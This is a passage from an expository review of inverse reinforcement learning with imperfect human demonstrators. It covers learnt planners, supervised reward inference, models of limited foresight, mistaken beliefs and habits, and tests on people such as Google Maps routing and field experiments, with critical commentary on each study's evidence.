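
The observer can invert this rule if they know $v$, the choice probabilities, the friend's initial uncertainty and how much the payouts vary. If payouts are normally distributed, the friend's uncertainty depends only on how many times they have played each machine, so the observer can calculate $\sigma_a$ without seeing the winnings. Rearranging the rule gives $\mu_a = \sigma_a v^{-1}(q_a) + \kappa$, and $\kappa$ cancels when the observer compares two machines.

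Suppose $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the initial and payout variances are both 1, and the friend has played machine A nine times and machine B three times. The uncertainties are then 0.32 and 0.5. If the friend picks A with probability 80%, they must believe that A pays 0.69 more than B. Raising this probability to 80.9% increases the inferred gap by only 0.03, but an equal rise from 99% to 99.9% increases it by 0.62. The observer therefore needs more accurate probabilities as the friend's choice becomes more certain.

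Petriconi and colleagues therefore count error only in rounds where the friend picks something other than their most-played machine and both machines have a reasonably high probability. They prove an upper limit on the average error that is proportional to the error in the estimated probabilities and shrinks as the game goes on. However, the average counts every other round as zero error, so it can fall as the friend settles on one machine even if the estimates don't improve. It is also hard to estimate a probability from a single choice. For one of their guarantees, they therefore assume that the friend changes strategy only after a batch of rounds, so the observer can count the choices within each batch.

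They tested several wrong assumptions in simulations with four machines, giving the observer the exact choice probabilities. When the friend followed a different learning rule from the assumed one, the errors were smallest for Thompson sampling and larger for two rules that were less similar to the assumed one. Using the wrong $v$ caused a limited error. But they excluded games in which the friend's choice probabilities were too far from those of the assumed rule, which left only three of 100 games for one of the rules in a test with eight machines. The tests therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the observer's model is badly wrong.

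In another test, the observer assumed an initial variance for one machine that was between a quarter of the true value and four times it. The errors were largest at first and generally shrank as the friend gained experience, because the data soon mattered more than the starting point. So an observer can recover from some mistakes about a learner by watching for longer, but not from the wrong temperature in the film example.

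### The limits of simulated biases

The researchers wrote these biases themselves, so they could always give the observer the right model or one close to it. In the earlier example of the student who missed a deadline, one researcher could simulate students who discount hyperbolically, and another could simulate students who underestimate how long papers take. Each could recover the simulated students' rewards by using their own model. But neither experiment would show which model to use for a real student, and the two models could lead to different conclusions about what that student wants.

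Identifying the right type of bias is also easier in simulations with a list of eight to choose from than it would be with people. Chan and colleagues gave each demonstrator only one bias, but a real student might be impatient, optimistic and distracted at once. The benefits of biased behaviour depended on the strength of the bias, and the simulations don't show how strong these biases are in people. Researchers also give simulated demonstrators their reward functions, so these experiments can't test whether a reward function is a good description of what a person wants.

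## Simulated demonstrators whose behavioural model is learnt

An observer who can't guess a demonstrator's bias could try to learn it from data. Shah and colleagues tested this by training a neural network to plan the way a simulated demonstrator does, then using the network to infer the demonstrator's rewards. They described their findings as mixed.

### Three assumptions

Behaviour alone can't determine both the reward and an unrestricted behavioural model, so Shah and colleagues restrict the problem with three assumptions:

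1. The demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments.
2. The demonstrator is close to optimal.
3. The observer knows the demonstrator's reward function in some of the tasks.

They always combine the first assumption with one of the other two. The first makes it harder to explain each policy separately, because a single simple planner has to account for thousands of policies. But it still allows a planner that seeks the lowest return, paired with rewards whose signs are all reversed. The second assumption counts against this planner directly, and the third provides evidence against it, because when the rewards are known, the observer can see whether the demonstrator moves towards high rewards or low ones.

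Shah and colleagues call the first assumption strong because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Someone who plans chess moves carefully may still underestimate how long a paper will take to write.

### A network that plans

Value iteration is a standard way to solve the Bellman equation. It starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly uses the equation to improve all the values. In a grid, each update to a square's value depends only on the rewards and values of nearby squares.

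A value iteration network is a neural network whose layers carry out roughly this calculation. For each action, one layer computes a weighted sum of the rewards and values of nearby squares, using weights learnt from data, and the next layer takes the maximum over actions. The network can therefore learn to plan as if slipping were rarer than it is, or as if distant rewards mattered less. Shah and colleagues' network repeats this update ten times, which may be too few for the longest routes around walls because each update carries information only a short distance.

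The network takes a map $w$ and a reward function $R$, and returns a policy $f_\theta(w,R)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Shah and colleagues compare its policies with the demonstrator's policies $\pi_i$ using the cross-entropy,

$$L(\theta,R) = -\sum_i \sum_{s,a} \pi_i(a \mid s)\, \log f_\theta(w_i,R_i)(a \mid s),$$

which is smallest when the two match. A computer can calculate how a small change in any weight or any reward would affect $L$. The observer can therefore hold the rewards fixed and improve the planner, hold the planner fixed and improve the rewards, or adjust both at once.

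Algorithm 1 is for an observer who knows some of the rewards:

1. Train the planner on the tasks with known rewards.
2. Hold the planner fixed, and adjust the rewards in the remaining tasks until its policies match the demonstrator's.

Algorithm 2 uses no known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal:

1. Generate random maps and rewards, and compute the optimal policy for each.
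2. Train the planner to reproduce these optimal policies.
3. Hold the planner fixed, and make a first estimate of the rewards behind the demonstrator's policies.
4. Adjust the planner and the rewards together, starting from these values.

Shah and colleagues tested both algorithms on random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. The demonstrator could move in four directions or stay put, and sometimes slipped sideways. The six basic demonstrators were an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, one with a short planning horizon, one that was overconfident about where each move would lead, and one that was underconfident. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all. The observer saw 8,000 complete policies from each demonstrator. For Algorithm 1, 7,000 of them came with their rewards, and the observer had to infer the rewards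 for the other 1,000. The researchers repeated the experiments with ten random seeds.

### Results and the cost of approximate planning

Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by computing the best policy for it and measuring the true reward that policy earned, as a percentage of the maximum. For comparison, they also trained the same network on simulated optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents, which amounts to assuming one of the standard models. Finally, they replaced the network with an exact planner based on the soft Bellman equation. The first two columns of figures in the table average their results for individual demonstrators.

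| Behavioural model | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, learnt from known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network, learnt jointly with the rewards from an optimal start (Algorithm 2) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
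| Network, learnt jointly without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, both learning algorithms did better than assuming either standard model with the same network. But Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is "dwarfed" by the cost of replacing an exact planner with a network. For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner led to 98.1% of the maximum reward, while Algorithm 1 led to 86.9%. (For Algorithm 2, their text gives 86.2% and their table 88.5%. The lower figure appears in the table under a variant that alternates between improving the planner and improving the rewards, so the text probably quotes the wrong column. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.)

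The results for the six demonstrators without noise support this conclusion. The exact planner beat both learning algorithms on all six, even though five had biases that it didn't model. Learning the bias also hardly improved on assuming optimality with the same network.

With noisy demonstrators, the order is reversed. When the demonstrator's only bias was Boltzmann noise, the exact planner led to only 8.7% of the maximum reward, compared with 91.4% for Algorithm 1. The network that assumed optimality did about as badly, at 8.5%, so the low reward probably came from the wrong behavioural model rather than from exact planning. To measure fairly how much reward is lost through approximation here, Shah and colleagues would have needed an exact planner with the right kind and amount of noise, which they did not include. Their conclusion therefore holds mainly for demonstrators without noise.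 Over all twelve demonstrators, Algorithm 1 beat the exact planner by almost 18 percentage points.

The score is also lenient. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality often works because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and a policy can do well by going there and staying. An observer could therefore score highly without knowing how the other six rewards compare.

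### Why good predictions can come with the wrong reward

Without the optimal start, joint learning led to 2.6% of the maximum reward for each of the twelve demonstrators, but it was the best method at predicting behaviour. To test prediction, Shah and colleagues kept the inferred rewards, moved the walls, and checked how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next action. For optimal demonstrators, joint learning without the optimal start was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for Algorithm 2 and 25.7% for the exact planner. Choosing a method by its predictions would therefore have meant choosing one of the worst at inferring the reward.

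For example, suppose a corridor has a reward of 1 at one end and 0 at the other, and the demonstrator always walks to the end with the reward of 1. During joint training, the network might assign −1 to that end and 0 to the other, while its planner learns to move towards lower values. Its predictions would then be perfect, and would remain so in a longer corridor. But an agent that planned optimally using the inferred rewards would walk to the wrong end.

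The cross-entropy measures only the combined output of the planner and the rewards, so the numbers in the reward map can mean anything as long as the planner has learnt to use them. Algorithm 2 starts with an optimal planner, which gives the numbers their usual meaning, in which higher is better. Training then adjusts the planner, and the cross-entropy does not preserve that meaning, so the algorithm relies on training ending at a solution near its starting point.

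### Learning the step from behaviour to reward

If the planner is the weak point, an observer who knows some rewards could do without one. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer the reward directly from behaviour. They repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment with 5,000 policies for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. For every demonstrator, their method did at least as well as Algorithm 1 and came close to the maximum reward. They conjecture that Algorithm 1 loses accuracy because it has to approximate the demonstrator's planning and then invert that approximation. This suggests that much of the loss Shah and colleagues found came from their kind of planner rather than from learning itself.

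The method also works when behaviour taken at face value is a poor guide to the goal. In one set of tests, a simulated robot arm demonstrated a goal by reaching for its mirror image on the other side of the table. The network learnt to reverse this, because the same goal always led to the same movement. If the arm had always reached for the middle of the table, whatever the goal, no method could have inferred the goal. In a harder task, the demonstrator pointed at the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. Schwarzer and colleagues scored policies by how close they brought the object to its goal on average, with 0 for the starting distance and 1 for the goal itself. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for policies trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods scored no more than 0.

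Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the inferred reward approaches the average of all the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by their probability. Ramachandran and Amir had shown that an imitator needs only this average. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough, that training finds the best weights, and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training data. The last assumption means that the demonstrator has to keep the same habits. A network trained on mirror-image reaching would put the goal on the wrong side of the table if a new demonstrator reached straight for it.

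The data requirements can be large. In a test where the arm circled the mirror image of the goal, Schwarzer and colleagues varied the number of training tasks and the number of states with known rewards in each task:

| Training data | Reaching for a goal | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks with 10,000 states each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 80 tasks with 10,000 states each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
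| 80 tasks with 100 states each | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Most failures occurred because the labelled states didn't cover everything a policy might try, so a policy could find states to which the network wrongly gave a high reward. In the same tests, a version that predicted the best action instead of the reward needed less data, scoring 0.86 on reaching with the smallest training set. A small error in a predicted action usually does less harm than one in a reward, which can change which policy is best. But a policy learnt this way would be wrong if the transition probabilities changed, whereas the observer could use an inferred reward to plan again.

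### Learning what kinds of agent there are

A learnt model can also start from knowledge of a whole population of agents. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes ToMnet, a network trained to predict the behaviour of agents it was not trained on. One part of ToMnet summarises an agent's past episodes as a short list of numbers describing its character. A second part summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and a third uses both summaries to predict its next action. The researchers trained all three parts together on many agents, so ToMnet learnt both what agents tend to have in common and how to recognise their differences quickly.

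Their simplest agents ignored their surroundings and chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent took the same action almost every time, though the action differed between agents. In another, most agents spread their choices more evenly. Suppose an observer sees a new agent move left once. With the distributions that Rabinowitz and colleagues used, Bayes' theorem gives a 96% probability that it will move left again if it comes from the first population, but only 25% if it comes from the second. ToMnet's predictions were close to the correct ones for the population it had trained on, and worse for agents from a different population. After training on a mixture of populations, it learnt to infer which one an agent probably came from.

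In other tests, ToMnet inferred from a few episodes which object an agent was after, and learnt that agents with limited vision can have false beliefs about where things are. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare inferring goals this way to IRL from a few examples. However, ToMnet predicts actions and outcomes, such as which object the agent will pick up, and doesn't produce a reward function that someone else could use for planning. Shah and colleagues suggest using this kind of network to infer a demonstrator's beliefs, and a similar method to learn which planners are common.

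### Writing the form by hand and learning the rest

Other researchers specify the form of the behavioural model and learn only a few numbers in it. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that several people are pursuing the same reward with different levels of skill. Demonstrator $i$ follows the policy

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta_i\, Q_{\theta+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\bigr).$$

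Here $\theta$ gives the weights of the shared reward, $\epsilon_i$ is demonstrator $i$'s error about those weights, $\beta_i$ measures how consistently they choose the better action, and $Q$ comes from the soft Bellman equation. The observer estimates all of these from the demonstrations. More precise demonstrators have more influence on the estimate of $\theta$.

Beliaev and Pedarsani tested this in small grids with five simulated demonstrators at a time, using 121 combinations of precision and accuracy. The resulting policies earned 30.3% more on average than those from maximum entropy IRL, which treats all the demonstrations as coming from one expert. The improvement was especially large when demonstrators consistently pursued the wrong reward.

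However, the demonstrations determine only the product $\beta_i(\theta+\epsilon_i)$, and many combinations of its parts fit equally well. Suppose three commuters have the same known precision, and their behaviour suggests that they value the bus over the bicycle by 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. The shared value could be 0.7, with errors of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, or it could be 0, with errors of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. For larger problems, Beliaev and Pedarsani add a penalty on the size of the errors, which in this example favours 0.7. But if all three commuters undervalue the bus by 1 because they remember last year's strikes, the estimate will be too low by 1. The simulated demonstrators in the grids had independent errors that averaged zero, so the experiment did not test shared mistakes. Beliaev and Pedarsani don't guarantee that their method finds a better reward than standard IRL, and outside the grids they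 measured only how well its policies performed.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, instead learn how far ahead each agent plans. An agent might prefer an orange star to a blue one but go to the blue star whenever finding the orange one would take a long search. The Boltzmann model can't explain this if the routes are equally long, because it assumes the agent already knows the value of every action. Jacob and colleagues assume a particular search method and infer, along with the rewards, how many steps the agent searches before it chooses. A search 20 steps deep passes through every smaller depth, so the observer can consider all 20 depths with about as much computation as the deepest search alone.

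Jacob and colleagues simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. Their model recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' actions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. They attribute the remaining mistakes to errors in the inferred rewards, but some must come from the agents' random choices. The observer's model had the same form as the one that generated the behaviour, so the test shows what is possible when the researcher has chosen the right search method.

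*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) allows the planning depth to change during a task. Its policies for different depths $h$ share one learnt reward, and the demonstrator is assumed to mix them:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_h p(h \mid s)\, \pi^h(a \mid s).$$

The weights $p(h \mid s)$ are learnt too, so the model can represent someone who looks far ahead at a difficult junction but not on a straight road. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) similarly lets the assumed rationality of people who give feedback to AI systems vary with each response, because lowering it for a whole scenario would also discount the responses that avoid the bias.

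These refinements matter only if a flexible reward can't make up for a poor behavioural model. Banerjee and colleagues found a case where it can't. Their simulated drivers frequently overlooked ice and drove over each of two icy patches between traffic cones about equally often. The researchers gave a standard IRL method the true rewards and let it add bonuses for driving on ice and fit the noise and discount factor. The best-fitting policy mostly drove over only the first patch and sometimes failed to reach the destination.

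### The data and assumptions each approach needs

| Approach | What the researcher supplies | Data used in simulation | When it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully hand-specified bias (Chan and colleagues) | The type and strength of the bias | Up to 30 actions | The demonstrator has a different type of bias |
| Hand-specified form, known reward (Banerjee and colleagues) | The reward and a list of things that may affect attention | 80 short trips per driver | The list leaves something important out |
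| Hand-specified form, unknown reward (Beliaev and Pedarsani) | How errors and noise affect choices | 40 trajectories from each of five demonstrators | All the demonstrators make the same mistake |
| Learnt planner (Shah and colleagues, Algorithm 1) | Known rewards in many tasks | 7,000 policies with rewards | The demonstrator plans differently in new tasks |
| Learnt step from behaviour to reward (Schwarzer and colleagues) | Known rewards in many tasks | 5,000 policies with rewards in the grids | New behaviour differs from the training data |

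The tasks differ, so the amounts of data aren't directly comparable, but they show that specifying a model's form by hand can reduce the data needed. Banerjee and colleagues had to estimate only three numbers for each driver in their traffic scenes, and 80 trips, or 12 minutes of driving, were enough. They suggest also learning the list of influences from data when there is plenty of it.

Shah and colleagues recommend combining the flexibility of learning with existing knowledge of human biases. Chan and colleagues' simulations support this, since assuming the right type of bias often helped even when the assumed strength was wrong. A researcher could therefore choose the type of bias and estimate its strength from the data.

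A fully learnt planner would be much harder to obtain for a person. Shah and colleagues' grids each had at least half their squares open, so every complete policy covered at least 98 squares. The 7,000 policies with known rewards therefore specified what the demonstrator would do in at least 686,000 situations. The algorithms could work from recorded trajectories instead, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that datasets of this size would be hard to collect from people. Pooling data from many people would make collection easier, but it would require assuming that they all plan in the same way.

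## Tests on people, in the laboratory and in the field

Researchers rarely know a real person's reward function, so they can't check an inferred one directly as they can in a simulation. Most instead hold back part of the recorded behaviour and check how well their model predicts it. This tests the reward and the behavioural model together, and a wrong reward can pass. A reward set to the logarithm of a commuter's policy predicts the commuter's behaviour perfectly until the bus timetable changes. The version of Shah and colleagues' method that predicted actions best was also one of the worst at inferring rewards. Comparing the results with other people's judgements, as Evans and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem, because those people can't observe the reward either.

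In the laboratory, an experimenter can know part of what participants want by setting them a goal and paying them for reaching it, although they may also want to have fun or finish early. In the field, researchers can use a change in prices or rules to test whether a model works in circumstances that its data did not cover.

### Pedestrians and drivers with limited foresight

Standard adversarial IRL assumes that people take all future rewards into account. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Jinil Kim and colleagues test their model, in which planning depth changes, on players of two computer games. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads, with points for moving forward and finishing early and penalties for being hit by a car. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane road and tried to overtake every car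 before their fuel ran out. The driving data came from an earlier study.

In the crossing game, the model mixes policies that add up the rewards over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and use a learnt estimate for all later rewards. The researchers train these policies first, then fit each policy's weight in the mix. The table gives the percentage of participants' actions that each model predicted correctly, on maps and traffic scenarios not used in training.

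| Model | Crossing roads | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several depths, with fixed weights during each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several depths, with weights that depend on the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |

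Limiting the planning depth and letting it vary each improved the predictions. But direct imitation did better in both games without inferring any reward, and in the driving game a simple rule did as well as imitation. There was therefore no reason to use IRL just to predict these players' next actions.

The new behavioural model also made little difference to the inferred reward. Its rewards correlated with those from standard adversarial IRL at an average of about 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 in the driving game, about as closely as two runs of the same method did. This agreement doesn't show that either reward is correct, since the methods share many assumptions. Jinil Kim and colleagues also gave the simulated players some of the game's real bonuses and penalties at the end of each attempt, so the inferred reward did not have to account for the behaviour by itself. They treat the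 reward as a description of how a participant values things in one game, and do not claim that it is the true reward or that it would apply elsewhere.

The inferred reward seems to contain more than a record of common actions. The researchers divided the crossing game into ten kinds of situation, according to the part of the road and how close the cars were. The inferred reward favoured moving forward over waiting in all ten, but in six of them the participants waited more often than they moved forward. We would expect this from people who want to get across but can see a car coming.

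The researchers also compared the inferred planning depths with questionnaires. In the crossing game, participants whose depth varied more between situations reported less anxiety (correlation −0.295). After allowing for game scores, the correlation weakened to −0.225 and was no longer statistically significant. In the driving game, more impulsive participants changed their depth more when close behind another car. The correlation was 0.29, or 0.42 after allowing for scores, but the corresponding result in the crossing game was not significant. The driving measure also changed a lot when the researchers retrained the model on the same data, with a reliability of only 0.17 to 0.28. These correlations are therefore weak evidence that the model measures real foresight. A better test, which the researchers suggest, would be to see whether people's inferred depth falls under time pressure.

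### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

When researchers know a person's goal, they can use behaviour to learn about other parts of the behavioural model. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, inferred what people believe their actions will do. They assume that a person follows a maximum causal entropy policy, but plans with believed transition probabilities instead of the real ones. When researchers know the reward, these beliefs are the only unknown, so they look for the beliefs that make the recorded actions most probable. They then keep these beliefs fixed to infer the reward in a new task.

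One training task is usually not enough to infer what a person believes the controls do. Suppose someone trying to reach a target on the right presses the left key. They may think that the left key moves them right, or that it takes them to the target wherever the target is. If they press the right key when the target is on the left, the observer can tell that they have the controls reversed. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks. They can also narrow the possible beliefs by assuming that people expect only results that some available action could really produce.

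One experiment tested reward inference on simulated users in a small grid. Standard maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the right rewards when it assumed that the users knew the real transition probabilities, but succeeded when it used the users' beliefs about those probabilities, learnt from other tasks. Learning beliefs and rewards together worked better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't separate beliefs from rewards.

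In the test on people, 12 participants played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of nine possible landing sites served as a task with a known goal. A program adjusted up to seven settings of the game's physics to find the values under which the players' actions looked most sensible. The result indicated that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. To help them, the program then calculated, each time a player pressed a key, where the spacecraft would have gone under the slower physics, and took the action that would bring it closest to that position in the real game.

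With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that the program had learnt the players' beliefs accurately. However, the help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might help even a player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that players might know the real physics and still plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. Slowing the game by the same amount, without using the inferred beliefs, would help separate these explanations.

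The goal was known throughout this experiment, so it did not test whether the program could infer a person's reward. Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a similar game and did check an inferred landing position against the real one.

In professional tennis, researchers can study behaviour outside the laboratory with a known goal. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Anderson and colleagues (2025) in which the state is the score within a game and the action is the direction of the serve. The server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. Using this reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, Anderson and colleagues could infer how servers think each direction affects their chances of winning. They argue that professionals serve suboptimally because these beliefs are distorted.

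For example, suppose that a game depends on one last point, and that a Boltzmann-rational server with a temperature of 0.05 serves wide 73% of the time and down the middle otherwise. The logarithm of the odds is about 1, so the server must believe that serving wide raises the chance of winning by 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If records showed that both serves win equally often, the observer would conclude that the server is mistaken. An observer who assumed that the server's beliefs were correct would instead have to conclude that the server enjoys serving wide.

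The first conclusion is more plausible here because professionals have strong reasons to want to win. But a server may also want to save energy or hide a favourite serve until a more important game, and this method would attribute the effects of such motives to false beliefs. The study is therefore evidence about beliefs only to the extent that we accept its assumption about the reward.

### Habits

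A player who misjudges gravity will make the same mistake on every landing. The Boltzmann model treats mistakes as independent, so it can't learn from a repeated one when the reward is already known. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, propose that people in effect choose a whole policy and then keep to it, with better policies being more probable:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta J(\pi)\bigr).$$

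Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. Each observed action raises the probability of the policies that would have produced it, so past behaviour helps predict future behaviour.

Suppose a commuter chooses between routes A and B each day, and always taking B would be worth 1 more than always taking A. An observer starts by treating every probability of taking A as equally likely, then weights each by its return, with $\beta = 1$. The observer initially gives A a 42% chance. After the commuter takes A on the first four days, that rises to 81%. The Boltzmann model would make the same prediction for the fifth day as for the first.

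Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The goal was known, and the model adapted to each player during a single game of less than three minutes. It predicted actions far better than the Boltzmann model, which in some environments did no better than random guessing. Laidlaw and Dragan's model predicted about as well as an imitation model trained on much more human data. It also helped train a program to cooperate, but that program was tested with a simulated person as its partner.

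Laidlaw and Dragan hope that inverting their model would give more accurate rewards than inverting the Boltzmann model, but they did not test this. The inferences could be very different. Suppose the observer initially thinks the commuter is equally likely to prefer either route, and that the preferred one is worth 1 more (per trip under the Boltzmann model, and for the policy as a whole under the new one). Under the Boltzmann model with a temperature of 1, four days on route A raise the odds that the commuter prefers A to 55 to 1, and each further day multiplies them by 2.7. Under the new model, the odds are only 1.9 to 1 after four days and never exceed 2.7 to 1. Someone who always takes the same route may like it best, or may just be used to it. If people do form habits in this way, an observer who counts each repeated choice as new evidence will become far too confident about what they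 want.

### Models trained on millions of choices

Psychology experiments are a large source of behaviour with known payoffs, since the instructions usually state what participants can win. In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from a written description of the experiment and a record of what the participant has done so far. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did.

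In principle, an observer could use Centaur as a learnt behavioural model by describing the same task to it with many different payoffs and looking for the payoffs under which it gives a person's choices the highest probability. Binz and colleagues did not do this, and there seems to be no published attempt since.

This would work only if Centaur's predictions depended on the payoffs the way people's choices do. Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested how much Centaur relies on the instructions by removing them or replacing them with misleading ones. In some tasks, it still predicted choices better than the psychological models. Patterns in a participant's earlier choices may therefore account for much of its success. These patterns help predict choices, but they don't show how the choices would change if the person wanted something else. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues criticised Centaur for behaving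 unlike people in other ways, such as recalling lists of 256 digits, when most people can recall about seven.

Even a model that correctly predicted how payoffs affect people's choices in experiments might not apply outside them. Participants usually play for small amounts of money or points, and an observer would have to assume that they make decisions about their health or career in the same way.

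### Routes in Google Maps

Much larger datasets exist outside the laboratory. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) inferred rewards for road segments around the world from 110 million trips. They started with a hand-tuned scoring rule that combines predicted travel time with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Their largest model, which has 360 million adjustable numbers, adds a neural network and a separate number for each road segment.

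They measured how often the highest-scoring route exactly matched the one a person took. For driving, this rose from 42.8% of trips with the hand-tuned rule to 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, tested in fewer cities, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative improvement of about 24%. Around half of the routes still did not match exactly, although many of these overlapped substantially with the route taken.

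Barnes and colleagues also compared several behavioural models. Their own model assumes that people consider all routes in detail for a limited number of steps and then expect to follow the best route to their destination. Ten steps worked best, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. The table shows the percentage of exact matches for driving in nine test cities. The hand-tuned rule achieved 42.7%.

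| Behavioural model | Reward is a weighted sum of road features | Reward uses a neural network and a number for each segment |
|---|---|---|
| Best route, with a margin over others | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Boltzmann rationality | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Limited horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% |

A more flexible reward improved the results by four or five percentage points. Switching among the last three behavioural models changed them by less than half a point. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the limited horizon did best because people plan this way. However, the improvement over maximum entropy was tiny, and they counted results as significant if $p$ was below 0.122, a more lenient threshold than the usual 0.05.

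Matching routes is mainly a test of prediction, but it also gives some evidence about the reward, because each destination creates a slightly different decision process and the same segment rewards have to explain trips to all of them. A reward that recorded only which turns people take on the way to one destination would be little use for another. This is also why the researchers inferred a reward instead of copying the routes directly. They can calculate each segment's reward once, store it, and use a fast search to find the best route between any two places.

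Still, the inferred rewards don't always describe what travellers want. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The hand-tuned rule therefore sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The new model gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the mistaken penalty. This reward corrected an error in the observer's description of the world, and doesn't mean that drivers enjoy passing through the gate. If somebody corrected the map but kept the reward, the model would send too many people that way.

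Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of their learnt rewards do not reflect people's true preferences. Models trained in one region also predicted less well in others. The researchers attribute this to local preferences, though local errors in the data could have the same effect. The recorded trips came from people who were using the app for navigation. Some of them may have taken a route because Google Maps recommended it, so the data may partly reflect the old scoring rule.

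### Checking predictions against new policies

Researchers can test a reward more severely by predicting how people will respond to a change before looking at what they did. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin of a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. The government introduced the programme as an experiment, paying families in some villages and using other villages as a control group. Todd and Wolpin estimated families' preferences from the control group alone and used these estimates to predict the effect of the payments. According to Rawat and Rust, the predictions were accurate.

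No family in the control group had received a payment, so a model that only copied their behaviour could not have made this prediction. Todd and Wolpin could make it because the wages that children give up by going to school varied, and a payment for attending school has much the same effect on a family's decision as a fall in those wages.

However, this test can't identify the true reward uniquely. A payment, like the rise in the commuter's bus fare, doesn't change the transition probabilities. So once the researchers know how much families value money, all the reward functions that fit the control group's policy give the same prediction. A change in the transition probabilities, such as a reform that made pupils more likely to pass each year, could distinguish between these rewards.

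Rawat and Rust also cite Lee and colleagues' study of serial fiction readers as a case where a structural model correctly predicted behaviour in a field experiment. But Lee's own summary, in *Selected Abstracts*, mentions no such experiment. It describes how the researchers used 15 months of reading and payment records to identify two main groups of readers, those who pay for the next episode and those who wait until it is free. They then simulated new policies and found, for example, that giving readers free access to some episodes can lead them to buy more later. Because these simulations are based on the inferred rewards, they can't test whether those rewards are right.

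The same summaries describe another study that could provide the data for a real test. An American fiction platform shortened the waiting times for episodes by different amounts across 10,000 series with over a million users. People read more when they had to wait less. Moderate reductions could increase revenue, but drastic ones could reduce paid reading. Researchers could estimate readers' rewards from their behaviour before the change and see whether their model predicts these effects.

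*Binge Consumption of Online Content* (2017) uses this kind of design. It models how students on Coursera, an online learning platform, choose between lectures, quizzes and breaks of different lengths. In one version of the model, students think only about the present, and in the other they look ahead to a limited extent. The researchers simulated how the timing of releases affects viewing and learning, then tested the predictions on data from after Coursera began to release all of a course's material at once instead of in sequence. This change affects what students can do next, so it tests the inferred preferences in a way that a discount on the course would not.

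### Information missing from medical records

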